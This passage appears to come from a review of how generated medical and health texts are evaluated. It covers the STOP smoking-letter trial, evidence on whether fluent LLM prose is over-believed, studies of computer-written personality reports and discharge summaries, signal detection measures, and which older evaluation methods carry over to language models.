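All of these studies measured the text or people's opinions of it. The trial of STOP, the Aberdeen program that wrote letters to smokers, measured whether readers changed their behaviour. *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports the medical results. *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (Reiter, Robertson and colleagues) discusses what the trial meant for text generation.

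Six general practices in Aberdeen identified 7,427 patients recorded as smokers. The researchers sent each a four-page questionnaire about their habits, their reasons for smoking and whether they intended to stop. 2,553 smokers took part, and the researchers randomly assigned them to receive a tailored letter, a standard letter or only a note of thanks.

For the tailored letters, STOP sorted smokers into seven categories by how ready they were to quit and how they weighed the good and bad points of smoking. It chose each letter's main topics from the category and the details from the smoker's answers. One woman had written that she smoked to cope with stress and feared gaining weight. Her letter addressed both worries, listed her likes and dislikes about smoking on a drawing of scales, and mentioned "several things in your favour", including an earlier attempt to quit that had lasted more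 than a month.

STOP produced the standard letter from a blank questionnaire, with some tidying by hand. The letter drew on the same expert-written text as the tailored letters and had a similar layout, so the comparison mainly tested the effect of tailoring.

After six months, the researchers asked everyone whether they had smoked in the last seven days. They asked those who said no for a saliva sample, which a laboratory tested for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Of the 154 people who said they had stopped, 89 passed the test and 33 had started smoking again before anyone could collect a sample. The researchers counted everyone without a confirmed result as a smoker.

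| Result | Tailored letter | Standard letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 857 | 846 | 850 |
| Confirmed as having quit | 30 (3.5%) | 37 (4.4%) | 22 (2.6%) |
| Remembered a letter about quitting | 64% | 46% | 21% |
| Kept the letter | 29% | 19% | |

The percentages for remembering and keeping the letter cover only people who answered the final questionnaire. The 21% who remembered a letter they had never received show how unreliable such answers can be, but the gap between the two kinds of letter is too large to be chance. Tailoring made the letter more memorable and more likely to be kept, so researchers who measured only memory would have chosen the tailored letter. But recipients did not rate the tailored letter as more useful or relevant, and it did not lead more of them to quit.

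The trial does not show that tailoring did harm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in quit rates, calculated from the published counts, runs from 2.7 percentage points worse with the tailored letter to 1.0 point better. A gain of one point would matter, because the standard letter's advantage over no letter was only 1.8 points. That advantage narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups (P = 0.07).

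The quit rates are much lower than the 19% and 25% in two earlier studies of computer-written letters, but those studies relied on smokers' own reports of quitting and left out people who dropped out. One also based its rate on light smokers who already intended to quit. Lennox and colleagues calculate that the same methods would have given them a rate of 20% or more.

### What the trial cost

Reiter and colleagues report that the trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, or £30 per participant. Most of the money paid for staff, and some paid for postage on more than 10,000 mailings. The researchers believed it was the longest and most expensive evaluation of an NLG system up to that time.

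The trial had to be large because few people quit. The researchers had planned for a rise in the quit rate from 8% to 13%, which would have needed 590 people per group, but the actual rates were 3.5% and 4.4%. By the usual formula, a trial needs more than 7,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Sending the standard letter, by contrast, was cheap. It cost between £37 and £89 for each additional person who quit compared with sending no letter, depending on how many of the patients who never replied were smokers. Lennox and colleagues therefore recommended mass mailings of the standard letter.

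### Why tailoring did not help

Reiter and colleagues give four possible explanations. A letter from the doctor's practice may work whatever it contains. Tailoring may need much more knowledge than a multiple-choice questionnaire can provide. STOP may have tailored its letters badly. Or the letters may have helped some groups that were too small for the trial to detect the effect.

There is some evidence for each. A short talk with a doctor leads about 2% of smokers to quit, and a letter may not be able to do much better. In an earlier pilot, a single mother said that a previous attempt to quit had failed because of the stress of a child's tantrum, which the questionnaire had no way to record.

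The evidence that STOP chose the wrong content is more specific. Its rules were based on a theory that people go through stages before they quit smoking, and that those who are not yet ready need motivation more than practical advice. Only about a third of the tailored letters explained how to stop, and the most common complaint about content was the lack of practical tips. Every standard letter included tips such as picking a day, telling family and getting rid of ashtrays. The stage-based rules may therefore have removed the most useful part of the letter.

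The best evidence for the last explanation comes from heavy smokers who did not quit. Those who received a tailored letter were 76% more likely to report moving closer to quitting than those who received no letter. But this was one of several subgroup results, and the researchers ran the analysis after the main one. The result also relies on stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than a saliva test.

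The trial doesn't show which explanation is right, because it compared whole letters. To find out whether a lack of practical advice explains the result, researchers would have to vary the advice and the personal details separately.

### Later trials and the number of letters

ESCAPE, a later trial in 123 general practices across the UK, gave 6,697 smokers either standard information or the same information with two reports tailored to them and their reading ability, one giving advice and one on progress. After six months, 3.2% of those with the reports and 2.7% of the others said they had not smoked for at least three months, a difference that could be due to chance. More people with the reports had tried to quit (32.3% compared with 29.6%), a significant difference. The reports may have prompted attempts without helping many people to sustain them. Because the reports came on top of the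 standard information, the extra attempts might be due to receiving more post rather than to tailoring.

Borland, Balmford and colleagues (2003), in *The effectiveness of personalized smoking cessation strategies for callers*, studied 1,578 people who had called an Australian helpline. After three months, 12% of those given standard materials were not smoking, compared with 12% of those given computer-tailored advice and 21% of those given tailored advice and follow-up calls from a counsellor. By 12 months the three groups no longer differed significantly. Borland and colleagues suggest that the tailored advice arrived at the wrong time and was poorly coordinated with the calls.

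Some trials look more favourable to tailoring because of what they compare it with. *Proactive interventions for smoking cessation in general medical practice* (Meyer, Ulbricht and colleagues, 2008) compared tailored letters with brief advice from a doctor and with a questionnaire alone. It did not include a standard letter, so a good result for the tailored letters could come from receiving any letter at all.

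Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials, separates the two effects in its review *Do printed self-help materials help people to quit smoking?*, which covers trials found up to March 2018. The review uses the risk ratio, which is the quit rate with tailored materials divided by the rate in the comparison group.

| Tailored materials compared with | Trials | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
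|---|---|---|---|
| No self-help materials | 12 | 1.34 | 1.20 to 1.49 |
| Standard materials, with fewer mailings | 9 | 1.42 | 1.20 to 1.68 |
| Standard materials, with equal contact | 10 | 1.07 | 0.89 to 1.30 |

When the tailored group received more mailings, 42% more people quit than with standard materials. With equal contact, the estimated gain was 7%, which could be due to chance, though the interval allows a gain of up to 30%. Much of the apparent benefit of tailoring probably comes from writing to people more often. But the two sets of trials differed in other ways, and repeated mailings can also be adjusted to a smoker's progress, which is impossible with a single letter.

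Personalisation is therefore weak evidence that a text will persuade, at least for printed advice about smoking. These trials did not test whether better writing makes a letter more persuasive, since none compared good prose with bad. An LLM could also use details that STOP had no way to collect, such as the story of the child's tantrum. That might make its letters more effective than STOP's, but this would need testing in a trial.

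### Persuading and informing

A letter like STOP's has the same goal for every reader. The woman worried about stress and weight received a list of reasons to be confident, but no list of reasons she might fail. Leaving out the second list is defensible because nearly all smokers benefit from quitting and the heading makes the letter's purpose plain.

A summary is different because the right action depends on the patient and, as in some of BT-45's scenarios, may be to do nothing. A summary that pushed every reader to act would have great influence but often mislead.

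Two texts about blood results could each be sent to 100 patients who need another potassium test and 100 who don't. Suppose the first led 80 patients in each group to book a test, while the second led 60 of those who need one and 10 of those who don't. The first text would change more behaviour, with 160 bookings compared with 70, but its effect would be the same whether or not patients needed the test. The scoring used for decisions in the neonatal experiments would give the first text 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the second 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

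BT-Family's reports fall between the two kinds of text, because they were meant to inform parents without frightening them. A parent who reads only about good trends may be calmer, but also less prepared for a setback or less likely to ask the doctor about one. Preference ratings cannot measure these effects.

Han's study has the same limitation. Its ratings cannot show whether a parent who read the LLM summaries would ask better questions on the ward or give medicines correctly at home. Measuring that would require a comparison like STOP's, in which some families receive an LLM summary, others receive a standard leaflet delivered in the same way, and researchers record what each family does.

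Such a trial could be smaller than STOP, because many health behaviours are far more common than quitting smoking. If half of patients had a recommended blood test after a standard leaflet, a trial would need about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Laboratory records would show who had the test, so researchers would not have to rely on patients' memories.

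## Perceived reliability: whether fluent prose is believed more than it should be

Readers usually act on a text only if they believe it, and they may believe it for the wrong reasons. A summary's perceived reliability is how accurate its readers think it is, regardless of its real accuracy. Suppose several general practitioners read the LLM summary of the invented patient and expect about 90% of its claims to be true. The table supports only one claim in four, so they trust the summary far too much. Readers can also trust a good summary too little and lose the time it should have saved them.

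Most of the worry about LLMs concerns excessive belief. The argument runs as follows:

1. An LLM's prose is as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right.
2. Readers take fluency as a sign of accuracy.
3. Readers seldom check the record.
4. They therefore believe the text more than the record warrants.

The argument above does not establish the stronger claim that prose convinces readers more than a table with the same content. If a table gave the invented patient's last potassium as 4.4 instead of 3.2, the wrong number would look as neat as the right one, and a busy reader might not check it either. To test this, researchers would have to put the same error in both formats and compare how many readers believed it.

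### Mistakes in good prose

*Black Box Warning* (2023), a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, describes a treatment plan that GPT-3.5 wrote for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. The plan was detailed and well organised, and a doctor from another specialty could easily have thought it sound. But it recommended starting HIV drugs immediately, which a randomised trial had found to increase deaths in such patients.

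Some wrong statements read badly, though. When senior physicians at New York University (NYU) discussed the errors they had seen in LLM summaries, they attributed many to awkward language and to events in the wrong order. A careful reader might have noticed something odd about those passages without opening the record.

Doctors also make mistakes in fluent prose, so AI-written summaries contrast more sharply with the output of older programs. When BT-45 reported that a baby's oxygen had "decreased" to a higher number, the wording was clumsy enough to make readers suspicious.

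### Ease of reading and judged truth

In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether ease of reading affects belief by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true slightly more often. Other experiments have found a similar effect for statements that people have already seen or heard, which are also easier to take in.

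These experiments make it plausible that fluency affects belief, but they show little about how much it affects a doctor's belief. Clear print is different from good prose. Also, few people know where Osorno is, so participants had almost nothing else to judge the claim by, while a doctor has medical knowledge and can open the record.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, suggest how prose might have a similar effect. An LLM's explanation connects observations to a conclusion in a complete story, which can make readers feel that they understand. It can also change what they see, so that someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border may see an ambiguous border as irregular. This is how the researchers interpret their results, and they did not test the interpretation separately.

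Readers can tell clarity from accuracy when asked about each, as nurses in Edinburgh did when they rated BT-Nurse's texts higher for clarity than for accuracy. Some LLM graders give polished text higher scores, but this is not evidence about how people judge it.

### Computer-written personality reports

The closest historical precedent is the computer-written personality report. From the 1960s, American psychologists and psychiatrists could send a company a patient's answers to a personality test and receive a report written by a computer. The usual test was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire for assessing mental illness. *Assessment of Validity in Computer-Based Test Interpretations* (Moreland, 1991) reviews the evidence on these reports. Moreland worked for National Computer Systems, which sold them.

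The programs used rules to turn scores into text, much as BT-Nurse did with signals. The first, at the Mayo Clinic, chose from 62 stored statements. A later commercial program had more than 30,000 sentences and, like others of its type, imitated the flowing prose of an expert consultant. About a quarter of eligible psychiatrists and psychologists in the United States used one early service during the 17 years it ran.

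Critics suspected, with reason, that readers would accept almost any such report. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and then handed them all the same description, taken mostly from an astrology book. On average, the students rated its accuracy 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists call it the Barnum effect when people accept vague, general statements as descriptions of themselves.

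Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, review the experiments that followed. In one, O'Dell (1972) gave people computer printouts with either a real or a fake interpretation of their test. Two other teams compared printouts with handwritten reports and found no significant difference in how readily people accepted them, so the computer's authority seems to have added little. People accepted a description more readily if it was flattering, or if the experimenter told them it was specifically about them.

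Forer's students were partly right to accept their personality profiles. "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" is true of nearly everyone, and Dickson and Kelly point out that people accept many such statements because they fit. A generic text can therefore have high claim precision and still be almost useless. For example, "the patient's blood results needed monitoring" is true of the invented patient and of most other people in the hospital. People often recognise false statements when these are specific, so the Barnum effect does not explain why anyone would believe "kidney function returned to normal", which is specific and false.

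### What clinicians made of the wrong report

Studies of clinicians are more relevant, because the clinicians were judging reports about their patients, not about themselves. Moreland describes an experiment that he and Onstad conducted in the 1980s with seven psychologists and a psychiatrist. The raters received two MMPI reports on each patient, one based on the patient's own scores and the other on a similar but different set. They believed that one report was standard and the other experimental, and did not know which was which. They rated 86 pairs, section by section.

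| Section of the report | Rated accurate, patient's own scores | Rated accurate, other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the test answers | 90% | 79% |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% |
| Relations with other people | 80% | 61% |
| Stability of behaviour | 90% | 75% |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% |

The raters noticed a difference in every section, most clearly for symptoms and diagnosis, but they still accepted nearly half of the diagnostic sections that came from the wrong scores. Not all of these acceptances were mistakes, because similar scores produce similar reports, and parts of the wrong report may have been true of the patient.

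A report from a randomly chosen test is easier to reject. In a 1982 study that Moreland also reviews, graduate students answered a different personality test as if they were patients. They rated the genuine reports good or excellent more than three times as often as the random ones. Most errors in LLM summaries are probably more like the report from similar scores than the random report, because the summary describes the right patient and the right illness but gets one detail wrong.

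Later studies disagree about how well clinicians can tell reports apart. Prince and Guastello (1990), in *The Barnum Effect in a Computerized Rorschach Interpretation System*, had four psychiatrists rate real and bogus inkblot-test reports on 12 outpatients. The researchers estimated the reports' power to distinguish one patient from another at only 5%, and found that 60% of the statements described typical outpatients. By contrast, Williams and Weed (2004), in *Relative User Ratings Of MMPI-2 Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, found that clinicians rated clients' own reports substantially higher for every program tested. In that study, 41 clinicians rated 257 reports from eight commercial programs, some based on the client's own test and others on the most typical test profile in that clinic.

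The second study is larger and covers more programs, so it is better evidence that clinicians notice whether a report fits. The first used a different test, and its reports may have contained little that a reader could recognise as wrong. A reader's ability to reject a false report depends partly on how many specific claims it makes.

None of these experiments varied the quality of the writing. A 1974 study by Chase, which Moreland describes, comes closest. Clinicians who knew the patients rated MMPI reports from three companies. They praised the English of the Caldwell reports and rated them highly, but complained about the English of the Behaviordyne reports and rated them poor. Chase then compared the reports with descriptions by psychologists who had worked with the patients or studied their histories, and by this standard the Behaviordyne reports were better.

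This is what one would expect if readers took good writing as a sign of accuracy. But Chase used only three test profiles, and the companies' reports differed in content as well as style, so the result is little more than a reason to test the idea properly.

### Data alone, or data with a report

A clinician who receives a report along with the test scores can check the report against the scores. Epstein and Rotunda (2000), in *The utility of computer versus clinician-authored assessments*, tested whether a report helps when the scores are also available. They sent 155 psychologists one of four packets about a patient: an MMPI profile alone, the profile with demographic details, or the profile and details with a report by either a computer or a clinician. The psychologists judged the patient's symptoms, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of staff at the patient's hospital.

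Psychologists with the clinician's report came closest to the staff's ratings. Those with the computer's report were generally not accurate, and when the test profile was ambiguous and did not seem to match the patient's diagnosis, they did worse than psychologists who had no report.

Readers evidently gave the computer's report more weight than it deserved, even though the packet also contained the scores. But the clinician's report, which was also prose, helped. The problem was therefore the content of the computer's report, perhaps because its rules suited typical profiles, and the experiment is not a reason to withhold prose.

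### Equal preference and more errors at UCSF

Studies of discharge summaries let us compare how much readers like a text with how many errors it contains. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. For each stay, they had one summary by an LLM and one by the patient's doctor, without knowing which was which.

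| Average per summary | LLM | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The reviewers had no significant preference for either author, and the small difference in overall quality could be due to chance, even though the LLM's accounts had 60% more errors. At first sight, smoother prose seems to have made up for lower accuracy.

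However, the study does not show that the prose misled anyone. The reviewers found the errors in the table, and they also judged the LLM's accounts more harmful overall. A physician can notice three errors in a short, clear account and still think it is as good as a longer one with two. Most of the extra errors were omissions (1.75 per account from the LLM and 0.86 from the doctors), and the LLM's accounts contained no more hallucinations than the doctors'. Reviewers who had not searched the notes could have missed the omissions regardless of how well the text was written.

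The reviewers also never rated how accurate they thought each account was. In another UCSF study, *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, 21 emergency physicians did rate accuracy. They compared very short summaries of 99 patients' histories and gave the LLM's summaries an average of 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the physician-written ones 3.40. But the study does not report how many errors the summaries contained, so the LLM's higher rating may have been deserved.

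To measure excessive belief, researchers need both figures for the same texts: how accurate readers think they are, and how accurate they are.

### Editing and leftover errors at NYU

Trainee physicians at NYU edited summaries of 100 hospital stays and changed a smaller share of the LLM's text than of other physicians' text. Senior physicians then compared the two edited versions for each stay and found more false statements in those that began as LLM drafts. The trainees may have trusted the LLM's prose and checked it less, but these findings don't establish that.

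The details in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* make this less certain.

| Average characters per summary | LLM draft | Physician's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the trainees | 197 | 359 |
| Removed by the trainees | 396 | 422 |

Only the difference in additions was statistically significant. The LLM's drafts needed less editing mainly because less was missing from them. Trainees cut almost as much from them as from the physicians' summaries, although the cuts were a smaller share of the LLM's drafts, which were longer. These counts are not strong evidence that trainees were reluctant to delete what the LLM had written.

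Eight senior physicians judged the results, with two of them comparing each pair. In 129 of the 200 comparisons they saw no difference in false statements. They preferred the version that began with a physician in 52, usually by a small margin, and the version that began with an LLM in the other 19.

The trainees may have overlooked a larger share of the errors in LLM drafts because the prose was convincing, or the LLM drafts may have had more errors to begin with. If an LLM draft contained four errors and a physician's summary contained two, trainees who missed half of each would leave two errors in the first and one in the second, despite checking both equally carefully. We can't tell which explanation is right because nobody counted the errors before the editing. The researchers list automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, as one of several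 possible causes.

Completeness could explain part of the difference too. The senior physicians found the edited LLM versions, which were also about 15% longer, more complete. A text with more statements has more chances to be wrong, even if each statement is just as reliable.

Another explanation is time pressure. The trainees had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) note that ten minutes with an unfamiliar record may not be enough to catch subtle errors. But the trainees had the same time for both kinds of text, so time pressure alone explains missed errors in general, and explains the difference between the two kinds only if the LLM's errors took longer to find.

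Some of those errors arose because the tool used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not take in a whole hospital stay. It therefore wrote summaries of summaries, a workaround newer models do not need, and often confused the order of events. NYU has since worked with Epic to link the facts in a draft to their source notes, which makes checking faster.

### How often readers check

There is little direct evidence of how often readers doubt a sentence in a summary and open the record to check it, and none of the discharge summary studies recorded this. The closest evidence comes from the heart failure experiment by Verma and colleagues, in which physicians relied on the summary alone far more for some kinds of question than for others. However, those who opened the record may have done so to check an answer or because they found none in the summary.

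Several hospitals now use LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages, and researchers have directly tested whether doctors catch errors in such drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct them adequately.

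That high failure rate shows that a doctor's review is a weak safeguard. We can't tell from this study whether fluency was the reason, because Biro and colleagues did not plant the same errors in badly written drafts, or in drafts they described as a colleague's. The physicians also knew that no real patient would receive the reply, which may have made them less careful.

Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to accept AI text as written. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. This is evidence against the idea that doctors accept whatever reads well. But the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so they may have been editing for length or tone, and a doctor making those edits can still miss an error such as a wrong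 dose.

Errors may also become harder to catch as they become rarer. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it is usually right. It adds that people are especially likely to rely too much on automation when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. Hospitals often introduce AI tools for those situations. In the simulation, more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors. If complacency works as the agency describes, physicians might miss an even larger share of errors if only one draft in a hundred contained one.

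### Doctors given flawed advice

A trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, tested how physicians perform when an LLM's advice is wrong. It enrolled 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions on each. The trial randomly assigned half the physicians to error-free suggestions and half to suggestions containing deliberate, clinically important mistakes. About 70% of physicians consulted the LLM. Physicians offered the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

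The digest calls the danger a "fluency trap", but all the suggestions in the trial came in an LLM's prose, so the trial did not vary fluency. It also had no group without suggestions, so the gap may partly reflect good advice raising scores as well as bad advice lowering them. The trial does show that neither medical training nor a course on AI fully cancels the effect of wrong advice.

### Varying the format and the correctness together

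An experiment testing whether prose makes people believe errors has to vary both the format and the accuracy of the content. Standing and Keays (1986), in *Computer assessment of personality*, did this with personality descriptions. They asked 64 people which of 66 traits they had, and three weeks later showed each person a description. It was either a plain list of traits or a computer-generated prose profile, and it was based on either that person's answers or someone else's.

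People rated the false descriptions as highly for accuracy as the true ones, and rated the prose profiles no higher than the lists. This supports the worry that readers believe descriptions too readily, but counts against the stronger claim that prose makes them more believable. However, the study averaged only 16 people for each of the four descriptions, so it could have missed a modest advantage for prose.

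The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is much larger. In its first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's answer, which was right for ten. Each person saw the answer in one of four formats.

| Format of the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when the AI was wrong (percentage points) |
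|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map of the relevant area | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With an explanation by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so a fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong means that more people agreed with it. Compared with the bare answer, the LLM's explanation increased agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and 6.5 when it was wrong. Wrong answers did more harm with the explanation than without it, and the difference was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (P = 0.035).

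Overall, people still gained most from the LLM's explanation, because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would help more than the bare answer only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)).

This is the best evidence that prose increases belief, but it does not isolate fluency. Unlike the bare answer, the explanation also gave reasons, such as an irregular border, and reasons can persuade people even in clumsy prose or a table. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompt may have made the LLM sound confident. One finding does suggest that the quality of the reasons mattered little. When the AI was right, people gained more from the LLM's text than from the heat maps or similar photographs, even where dermatologists had judged the explanations poor.

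In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong answers from the AI, in any format, barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians because they can test an explanation against what they know. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu adds that for less experienced people the explanation itself may become part of the evidence.

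The physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, though, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have been misled with no drop in measured accuracy. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

Other results support the idea that expertise helps. Medical students who did the same task followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But physicians were less independent when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. With LLM explanations, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when they saw its answer first. The order matters for summaries because doctors normally read a summary before the record, and often to avoid reading the record.

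Neither experiment used a patient's record. None of the studies of clinical summaries described here gave readers the same data as a table and as prose, with a correct and an incorrect version of each. For the invented patient, such a test would need only four versions, a table and a paragraph with a last potassium of 3.2 and another of each with 4.4. A fifth version, a clumsy paragraph with the wrong value, would show whether any effect came from fluency or from prose of any quality.

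### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose researchers ran this test with many statements and asked readers to flag any that looked wrong. If readers of prose flagged fewer errors than readers of tables, prose might have made it harder to tell wrong statements from right ones, or it might have made readers less willing to flag anything.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal on a radar screen, separates the two. It needs two rates. The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong statements that readers flag, and the false alarm rate (F) is the share of correct statements that they flag by mistake. Two measures follow from these:

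sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for a share of 0.50, 0.524 for 0.70, −0.842 for 0.20, and −1.282 for 0.10. The theory assumes that each statement arouses some doubt, that wrong statements arouse more on average, and that a reader objects when the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average doubt for wrong statements and for correct ones. The criterion is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means that the reader needs more doubt before objecting.

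The following results are invented.

| | Table | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Readers of prose miss half the errors, compared with 30% for readers of tables. Nearly all of this difference comes from greater reluctance to object, since sensitivity is almost the same. If the prose readers had kept a sensitivity of 1.37 and only raised their criterion to 0.64, their hit rate would still have fallen from 0.70 to 0.52. Reporting hit rates alone would wrongly suggest that prose makes people much worse at spotting errors.

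A warning that the text may contain errors could lower readers' criterion for judging a claim wrong, so they would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Raising their sensitivity would take something that helps them tell correct claims from incorrect ones, such as a link from each claim to the value it is based on.

In Moreland and Onstad's experiment, clinicians rejected 52% of the diagnostic sections based on the wrong scores and 18% of those based on the patient's own. If every section based on the wrong scores is counted as false, sensitivity is about 1.0 and the criterion is about 0.4. The clinicians could tell the reports apart to some extent but leaned towards accepting them. Laypeople in the dermatology study showed a similar lean when given an LLM's explanation, rejecting fewer of the AI's answers, both wrong and right.

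A high criterion can be reasonable. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are wrong. At the invented rates, table readers would catch seven errors and raise 18 false alarms, while prose readers would catch five and raise nine. The table readers would catch two more errors but make nine more needless checks, or 4.5 for each extra error caught. If only one statement in 100 were wrong, they would make about 50 more needless checks for each extra error caught. Skipping 50 checks may be reasonable if the error is a misspelt name, but not if it is a wrong final potassium value for a patient going home on furosemide.

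## Which of the older evaluation methods carry over to language models

BT-Nurse listed resolved problems as current because of a misread database table. The error would recur whenever the table held the same kind of entry, and a programmer could remove it from all later summaries with one fix. The team could then rerun the program on data from old shifts to confirm that the fix worked.

Developers cannot trace an LLM's mistake to a single line of code. They can reword the prompt, but the new wording may cause different mistakes in other summaries. Even with the same prompt and record, a model can write a different summary each time, because the software normally picks each word at random from the likely ones. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which the researchers limited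 this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. That setting does not prevent summaries from changing when the supplier replaces the model with a new version.

The input also differs, because most LLM summarisers read clinical notes, which may be wrong. An evaluator therefore needs to judge both whether each claim in an LLM summary agrees with the notes and whether it is true of the patient.

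| Older method | What carries over | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| Experts mark mistakes | Marking, categories and majority vote | More texts, repeated runs, and two verdicts per claim |
| Readers rate texts | Accuracy ratings by staff who know the patient | Specific questions in place of readability and total scores, which often no longer separate texts |
| Analysts read whole texts | The search for faults of order, cause and emphasis | A count of each fault in a larger sample |
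| Decision experiments | Rotated formats and scored choices | Saved texts, planted errors and access to the record |
| Ward trials | Use with real patients, and comments from staff | A log of model and prompt versions, and checks after each change |
| Randomised trials | Comparison with a realistic alternative | A plan for model updates during the trial |

### Marking mistakes and rating texts

Asking experts to mark specific problems in a text carries over best, because they need to know only the text and the evidence. In his 2026 overview of the field, Reiter reports that more evaluators now use this method, since rating scales work less well on high-quality LLM text. Using online workers is also riskier than before, because they may have an LLM do the task.

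The older methods are harder to apply to language models mainly because mistakes have become rarer. Thomson and Reiter's annotators found 418 mistakes in 21 basketball reports. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found in LLM consultation notes, 21 notes would contain about nine mistakes. Comparing two good systems therefore takes far more text, and annotators who find nothing in most of it may become less attentive.

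Ratings have lost more of their value. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who did not know the source scored each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Every median was 4.5 or 5. The LLM's summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences cancelled out in the total score, which had a median of 14 out of 15 for both the LLM and the doctors. A direct question about trust showed a clearer difference. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries but only 85.3% of the LLM's, and nine of the LLM's (3.1%) were judged untrustworthy.

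Readability ratings can still be informative because a low score points to a problem, although a high score is little evidence that a text is safe. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes averaged 4.64 out of 5 for readability and the LLM's notes averaged 4.00. Raters gave the top mark to 71% of the physicians' notes and 25% of the LLM's.

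Raters also disagree about good texts. In the NYU study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, pairs of senior physicians gave the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging. They came within one point of each other 63% to 88% of the time. With that much disagreement, evaluators need many ratings to show that a small difference in average scores is real.

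Hiding the source of a text from raters is difficult. In Kyoto, raters guessed whether each document came from a clinician, an LLM, or a clinician editing an LLM's draft. They correctly identified 76% of the discharge summaries by clinicians and 60% of the edited drafts, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. Raters who recognise LLM text may score it according to their opinion of LLMs.

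### Reading texts as a whole

The discourse analysts who studied BT-45's texts found faults that a count of wrong facts would miss, such as related events with no link between them. Their method works unchanged on LLM text, but the findings need different follow-up. BT-45's developers could look for the rule that separated two temperatures in a text. If an analyst notices that an LLM summary puts a treatment before the reason for it, nobody knows how common that fault is, so someone has to define it and count it in a larger sample.

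Reiter expects such qualitative work to become more important, partly because numerical results become outdated quickly as new models appear. He recommends interviews and focus groups as well as analysis of the texts. Qualitative explanations can also become outdated. NYU's senior physicians noticed events in the wrong order, and these errors came largely from a workaround that newer models do not need. This type of error is still worth looking for, because Zhang and colleagues found that much newer models also placed events at the wrong time.

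### Experiments with readers and trials on the ward

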